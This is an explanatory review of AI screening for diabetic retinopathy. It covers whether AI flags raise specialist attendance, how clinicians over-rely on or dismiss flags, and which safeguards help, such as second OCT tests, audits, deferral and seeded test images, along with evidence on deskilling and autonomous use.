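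To find true losses, a service would have to remove false flags and patients already in treatment from the list, then check who was left. The doctors in the Australian study named a clear referral pathway as the most important condition for using AI routinely, which suggests they saw a risk here.

Staff referred 28 patients for any new eye problem. Three months later, the researchers could reach only 15 of them, nine of whom had seen an optometrist or ophthalmologist. Several of the other six said they had forgotten they were supposed to go.

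### Does AI get more patients to a specialist?

Patients are more likely to see a specialist after AI screening, but this is weak evidence of whether clinicians use the flags well. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that patients in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend, a difference of about 24 percentage points. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because the results varied so much.

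The six studies also made quite different comparisons.

| Setting | Comparison with the AI pathway | Attended, AI pathway | Attended, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people | Advice to see an eye doctor, without screening | 64% | 22% |
| US, primary care | Routine referral in earlier years | 55% | 19% |
| Rwanda | Referral advice days later, after human grading | 52% | 40% |
| China | Human grading | 78% | 58% |
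| Thailand | Grading by nurses | 89% | 71% or 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Grading by specialists | 36% | 12% |

Rounding aside, the two largest gains are in the first two rows, and both come from replacing a general referral with a targeted one. In the trial reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), the 64% figure is for young people who had just learned that the AI had found a problem, while the 22% figure is for those who had only heard that people with diabetes should have their eyes examined. The first group unsurprisingly went more often, and a human grader who delivered the same news immediately might have had the same effect.

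Several pathways also included extra help, such as text reminders in Thailand and phone calls to book appointments in one of the American studies. Leigh and colleagues give two figures for attendance without AI in Thailand, 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another. If the higher figure is correct, the difference in attendance with and without AI could be due to chance.

Another American study, from Johns Hopkins, found a similar pattern. The Ophthalmologist reports that, among 3,745 adults referred to the Johns Hopkins eye centre, those screened with AI were more likely to attend, particularly African-American patients. The study used existing records from a single health system, so it cannot establish that AI caused the higher attendance.

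### The Tanzanian trial

A randomised trial in Tanzania found that AI screening nearly doubled attendance at specialist clinics. The trial involved 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Of the patients with referable DR, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks of AI screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Those who attended also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days instead of 36.9, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

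Under the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), patients in the AI group got their result and face-to-face counselling straight after the photograph, with no clinician checking the result. In the standard group, trainee ophthalmologists graded the photographs, and patients usually got their result and the same advice by phone two to four weeks later.

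Unlike most attendance studies, this one counts everyone with true referable DR, including patients whose disease the first reading missed. Its main result therefore combines two things:

- share of diseased patients who attend = share whom the reading identifies × share of those who then attend

SELENA+ had a sensitivity of about 92% in Zambia. If it did as well in this trial, about 39% of the patients it correctly flagged went to the clinic. The figure for the trainees' correctly identified patients would be 20% if the trainees also found 92% of cases, or 30% if they found only 60%. Attendance among correctly identified patients could therefore have improved by 19 percentage points or only nine, and any remaining gain would come from better detection. The protocol includes a plan to report the accuracy of both readings, which would show how much each factor contributed.

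The trial cannot show whether clinicians accept or reject correct flags, because nobody in the AI group could overrule one. It does show that, even with an immediate result and counselling, nearly two thirds of patients with referable disease did not reach the clinic within eight weeks.

### Does an over-read cost patients time?

Having a person check the AI's result, called an over-read, may reduce attendance at follow-up appointments even when that person confirms every correct flag, because it delays the result. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) compared three ways of screening patients in the Bay Area: IDx-DR alone, human readers alone, and IDx-DR with an over-read. Patients got results within 48 hours from IDx-DR alone, but waited up to seven days with the other two methods.

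| Who produced the result | Positive patients seen at the university eye institute |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 99 of 279 (35.5%) |
| Human readers | 14 of 117 (12.0%) |
| AI, then human over-read | 12 of 103 (11.7%) |

The table counts only visits to one institution, so it may exaggerate how much a few days' delay reduced attendance. Within 90 days, 69.2% of the AI-only group had seen an ophthalmologist somewhere, about twice the share recorded in the table. In a phone survey, most patients who attended said they had chosen the location based on their primary care referral. If doctors sent patients to different clinics at different times, the table may partly reflect where patients went rather than whether they went.

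The Rwandan trial gives a better estimate of the effect of waiting because it assigned patients at random. The AI had flagged every patient, and the two groups were meant to differ only in whether they got the result immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one, a difference that chance could only just explain.

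If an over-read causes a similar delay elsewhere, about 12 of every 100 correctly flagged patients would miss their appointment because of the wait. The Thai over-readers would have rejected the flags of a comparable number, between 7 and 17 of every 100. Measuring only graders' accuracy would not reveal the 12 missed appointments, because those patients' records would show a correct flag, a correct over-read and a referral.

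## Which safeguards make clinicians use AI flags better?

Sending clinicians fewer false flags has worked better than trying to change how they respond to flags. In experiments, accuracy barely changed when readers had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result, saw an explanation of that result, or watched a warning about the AI's mistakes. Audits and regular practice without AI sound sensible, but the arguments for them rely mostly on arithmetic and analogy.

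### Reading before the AI result appears

A clinician who must record an answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. This should reduce over-reliance but could increase under-reliance, because people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show readers the AI's results. Its participants were 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, so the evidence for diabetic retinopathy is very indirect. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw them and could revise their answers.

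| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first made the radiologists agree with the AI less, but it did not make them more accurate. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present and a reader who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The last two rows are more useful, and suggest that radiologists who answered first resisted more of the AI's mistakes but made less use of its correct results. On those figures, answering first would help only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences could be due to chance, so this threshold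 is very rough.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they probably kept many wrong answers that it could have corrected. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. Both groups averaged roughly 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a reading they have just finished.

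Having clinicians record their own answer before seeing the AI's suits assistive use better than an over-read, where graders already know that the AI has flagged every image in the queue. Even in assistive use, some of the Aalborg ophthalmologists objected to answering first because they would lose their quick overview. None of the diabetic retinopathy experiments compared answering before and after seeing the AI's result.

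### Explanations

Explanations of AI findings should reduce both automation bias and under-use, by exposing bad reasoning and making good reasoning more convincing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read case histories with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

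| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap offset about two points of the harm from the biased models, which could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmap could have a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm.

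University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To catch the error, clinicians had to understand what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place and discard the prediction.

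Heatmaps may also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap.

The marked regions in Djoumessi's DR experiment look more promising, at least for mild disease, although their benefit there could be due to chance. A small box around a red dot is much easier for a grader to assess than a heatmap, because the grader can check the dot in the photograph without knowing how the model works. Boxes mainly help graders accept correct flags, and they don't reveal lesions that the AI has missed.

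A DR service should therefore prefer displays with a few lesion marks to heatmaps. It should also be wary of colouring images that the AI has called healthy, because such displays seem to have led readers in Mexico and at Moorfields to overrule correct results.

### Warning clinicians about AI

A simpler idea is to tell clinicians that the AI makes mistakes. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a pilot with 92 radiologists. Each rated both breasts in 15 mammography examinations with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong in eight of its 30 suggestions. Before starting, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. A separate part of the pilot varied how much explanation came with each suggestion.

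Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected their errors. The pilot had only about 13 radiologists in each group, so it could have detected only large effects. One of the explanations, a chart of the features behind the AI's suggestion, had little chance of working because radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

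When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. A stronger video warning that made them disagree more often, without helping them judge when to, could easily have caused more errors than it prevented.

### Where to set the flag's threshold

A service that shows confidence scores still needs to choose a good threshold. In the veterinary experiment, the screen showed the AI's score for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of findings scored from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those scored from 60% to 65%. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI reported 25% and 40%, respectively.

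The second group gave nearly all its answers before seeing the AI, so its 15-point rise must come from the findings themselves or from chance. The first group's rise was 28 points, and the 13-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect, even though the scores on either side of the line were almost the same.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags, which should make graders less likely to dismiss true ones, but it also makes the AI miss more disease. The North East London results give an idea of the trade-off, although they compare different products rather than two settings of the same product. Per 1,000 patients, NEC's system correctly flagged 18 more people with referable DR than MONA's (123 against 105), but raised about five times as many false flags.

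If graders using MONA's system dismissed 5% of true flags, about 100 patients with referable DR would reach a specialist. Fewer would do so with NEC's system if its extra false flags led graders to dismiss more than 19% of the true ones. That is plausible, since the consensus of specialists at Stanford would have rejected 24%. The best threshold for a service therefore depends on how its graders react to flags, as well as on the software's accuracy.

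### A second test before referral

The most convincing result in diabetic eye disease comes from adding another test between the AI flag and the referral. *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial behind the earlier figures on false flags for macular swelling.

The software first ran silently, without affecting care, on 1,200 scans from 603 patients in Hong Kong. It rejected 7.2% of the scans as ungradable and marked 4.4% of the rest as uncertain. Its sensitivity for swelling was 98.8% and its specificity 90.7%.

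In the randomised trial that followed, the usual pathway referred every patient whose photographs suggested swelling. In the new pathway, the AI read an OCT scan first, and ophthalmologists decided what to do when the AI was uncertain. The researchers' university, CUHK (2026), published the counts.

| | Photographs only | Photographs, then AI-read OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 137 |
| Referred | 139 | 54 |
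| Had swelling | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without swelling | 96 | 13 |
| Share of referrals that were false | 69.1% | 24.1% |

The two percentages are shares of referrals, not of patients. Each group happened to include 96 patients without swelling, so the new pathway avoided 83 of 96 needless referrals, or 86%. CUHK's headline figure of 60% is closer to the fall in all referrals, necessary or not.

The new pathway missed none of the 41 patients with swelling, but with so few patients, its true miss rate could easily be several per cent. For ethical reasons, every patient in the trial eventually saw a specialist, so nobody came to harm by being held back, and the researchers could check that the patients the pathway had held back had no swelling.

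About three quarters of the patients referred through the new pathway had swelling, compared with three in ten through the old one. That gives a specialist much less reason to doubt the next referral, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure how clinicians responded to flags. The pathway needs an OCT machine and someone to operate it. A clear OCT result rules out only swelling, so a patient with new vessels on the optic disc still needs a referral.

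### Letting the AI hand over difficult cases

The Hong Kong system marked 17 of the 137 patients in its group as uncertain and left them for a doctor to assess. This is a simple form of deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Clement Tham, who heads CUHK's eye department, told the university that AI should help with clear-cut cases while doctors make the final assessment of uncertain ones.

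That rule considers only the AI's doubts. A model that learns to defer also considers how well people do on similar images. Its developers collect images with an AI score, a human reading and a reference diagnosis, then train it to follow a rule like this:

- defer to the human if the human's chance of being right on this image is greater than the AI's chance of being right

A service that considers a missed case worse than a needless referral can give the two errors different weights.

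In the lung pathology trial, the AI was right more often on its least confident cases than pathologists working without it were across the whole trial. Handing all those cases to the pathologists would have increased the number of errors. Handing clinicians all the blurred retinal photographs could have the same effect.

With deferral, clinicians never see the cases the AI keeps, so they can't misuse its findings on them, but nobody checks its confident mistakes either. For the cases the AI hands over, Agarwal and colleagues' work on chest X-rays favours hiding its opinion from the clinician. A learned deferral rule can also go out of date when new graders join or a clinic buys a different camera, since either can change whether the AI or the graders are better at reading certain images.

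### A second reader for overruled flags

Another way to keep correct flags from being dismissed is to have a second person check each flag that a grader overrules. Similarly, staff at some American child-welfare hotlines need a supervisor's approval before they dismiss a call about a child at high risk, according to Fogliato and colleagues.

In the earlier worked example with 10% prevalence, a grader overruled 72 flags per 1,000 patients, nine of them correct and 63 false. If a second reader with the same habits but independent errors reviewed those 72, they would refer about eight of the nine patients who needed it, but also 19 of the 63 who did not. That is a little over two needless referrals for each extra patient correctly referred, compared with seven if the service referred every flagged patient without an over-read. In practice, the nine dismissed cases would probably be hard for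 the second reader too, so the benefit would be smaller.

This safeguard does nothing about over-reliance. In the same example, no one would check the 27 false flags the grader accepted. The safeguard could even make over-reliance worse, because a busy grader will be tempted to accept a flag with one click rather than overrule it and face a second opinion and perhaps an awkward conversation.

### A workable audit

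To detect both automation bias and under-use, a service has to check a sample of cases where clinicians agreed with the AI as well as cases where they overrode it. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026), a study of wet macular degeneration, used a common shortcut in which senior graders re-examined only the cases where the AI and the treating specialists disagreed about an injection. This saves time but misses any error that the AI and the specialist share.

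Suppose a DR service screens 20,000 patients a year, with the same disease rate, AI and graders as in the worked example. The AI flags 3,600 patients, half of them correctly. A yearly audit could look like this:

| Image sets | Number per year | Sample to regrade | Errors the audit should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag accepted | 2,160 | 300 | 75 needless referrals |
| Flag overruled | 1,440 | 300 | about 38 wrongly dismissed patients |
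| No flag | 16,400 | 1,640 | about 20 missed patients |

The auditors should regrade the sets in random order without seeing the AI result or the first grade, and a third grader should settle disagreements. Without the third grader, if the auditors misjudged 5% of the overruled sets, the share of wrong overrides would appear to be about 16% instead of 12.5%.

The service can then scale each sample up to the full year and calculate two rates:

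- share of true flags dismissed = wrong overrides / (wrong overrides + correct referrals)
- share of false flags accepted = needless referrals / (needless referrals + correct overrides)

With these numbers, the audit would estimate the first rate at about 10% (margin of error 7% to 13%) and the second at about 30% (26% to 34%). At a minute per set, regrading would take about 37 hours a year, plus time for disputed cases.

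Spreading the audit over the year would let the service recall wrongly dismissed patients sooner and notice changes in the error rate. Each quarter, the auditors would regrade 75 overruled flags and expect to find about nine that were wrongly overruled. Finding sixteen or more could trigger an investigation, since that would happen only about 2% of the time if the error rate had not changed. If the error rate doubled, the audit would reach this threshold in about four quarters out of five.

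The yearly sample is too small to judge individual graders. If six graders shared the work equally, each would have overruled about 50 of the flags in it. A typical grader would have wrongly overruled six of them, but chance alone could produce anything from two to 11.

The audit also can't distinguish over-reliance from ordinary misreading. To separate them, the service could take some of the images on which graders wrongly accepted a flag and show them to the same graders months later, without the flag and mixed with unflagged images. For comparison, it should also return some images that the graders first read without AI.

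### Test images and feedback

**Seeded test images** are old photographs with a settled diagnosis that the service mixes into the queue as if they were new. Some carry a correct flag and others a false one, so the service can check, without regrading any images, whether graders dismiss correct flags or accept false ones. In the imagined service, each grader reviews about 600 flags a year, so 30 test images would make up about 5% of their work.

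The service would need to prevent test images from triggering real referrals, and it should tell graders that some images are tests. It should also use a realistic mix of test images with and without disease. If most showed disease, graders could learn that accepting flags is usually right.

Feedback needs the same balance. Graders who hear only about patients they wrongly dismissed will learn to accept more flags, including false ones, while those who hear only about needless referrals will learn to reject more, including correct ones. None of the DR experiments tested whether feedback or seeded images improve grading, so a service that introduces either should compare its audit results from before and after the change.

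### Does routine AI use erode skill?

Every safeguard that relies on a human check depends on that person still being able to read the image unaided. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres began using it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the margin of error around this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

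The two sets of colonoscopies involved different patients at different times. The researchers accounted for age and sex, but other changes in patients, staff or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez considers the study a signal rather than proof, and Scimex reports that the researchers also stress the limits of an observational study.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

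| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI but didn't clearly keep the benefit.

The Norwegian result does not disprove the Polish one. Most of the doctors did only about 100 to 300 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few to change their habits. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. And the trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to overlook. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes another reassuring sign. It is reasonable to worry about lasting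 harm to unaided skill, but such harm has not been established.

It is also uncertain whether any of this applies to DR graders, who study still photographs and can look again. Graders might lose practice at searching for a single microaneurysm if they come to depend on the AI's boxes, and they might gradually forget how varied healthy retinas look if they see only flagged eyes.

*Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026) reports that researchers from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, working with flight safety experts from Lufthansa, want medicine to adopt some of aviation's precautions. They propose that hospitals measure how well clinicians perform without AI, then require a minimum amount of unaided practice, much as airlines require pilots to fly manually. Trainees would learn to reason independently before using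 AI. Clinicians would rehearse AI failures in simulations and face unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI during routine work.

These proposals are untested, and unaided practice on real patients can lead to missed cases. If unaided graders missed as many extra cases as in Google's experiment, a service with 1,000 referable patients a year that had a tenth of them read without AI would miss about eight more. It could avoid this by having graders practise on old photographs, or by showing them the AI result after they answer. Having graders answer first would both give them practice and measure their unaided skill, which may be a better reason to do it than any gain in accuracy.

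### Removing the human reading

Autonomous AI gives a result without a clinician's review, which rules out both automation bias and under-use of AI findings and avoids the delay of that review. Sánchez describes a pivotal trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system detected diabetic retinopathy with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

At that sensitivity, the software misses about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, and without an over-read, no one catches them. False flags also go unchecked until the patients reach the specialist clinic. This can be a heavy burden on the clinic where specificity is lower, as it was at Stanford.

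DR screening systems can also miss other eye diseases. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* notes that the US authorisations for LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS cover more-than-mild DR and swelling at the macula. Patients therefore need to know that a negative result does not replace a full eye examination.

After AI flags a scan, the patient still has to see a specialist. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes a randomised trial at two clinics in San Diego County that tries to make this more likely. Every positive result is linked to an immediate retina appointment, and every ungradable one to an urgent referral. The researchers will follow patients for 180 days.

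Autonomous use also removes the human readings that would reveal a decline in the software's performance. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis that was already in use when an outside evaluation found it performed poorly. An autonomous DR service could also get worse without anyone noticing after a change of camera or patient population. In the audit above, only about 1.2% of unflagged patients had referable disease, so a check of 100 negative results would probably find one missed case or none. An autonomous service would need people to regrade well over a thousand negatives a year to know how much disease it was missing.
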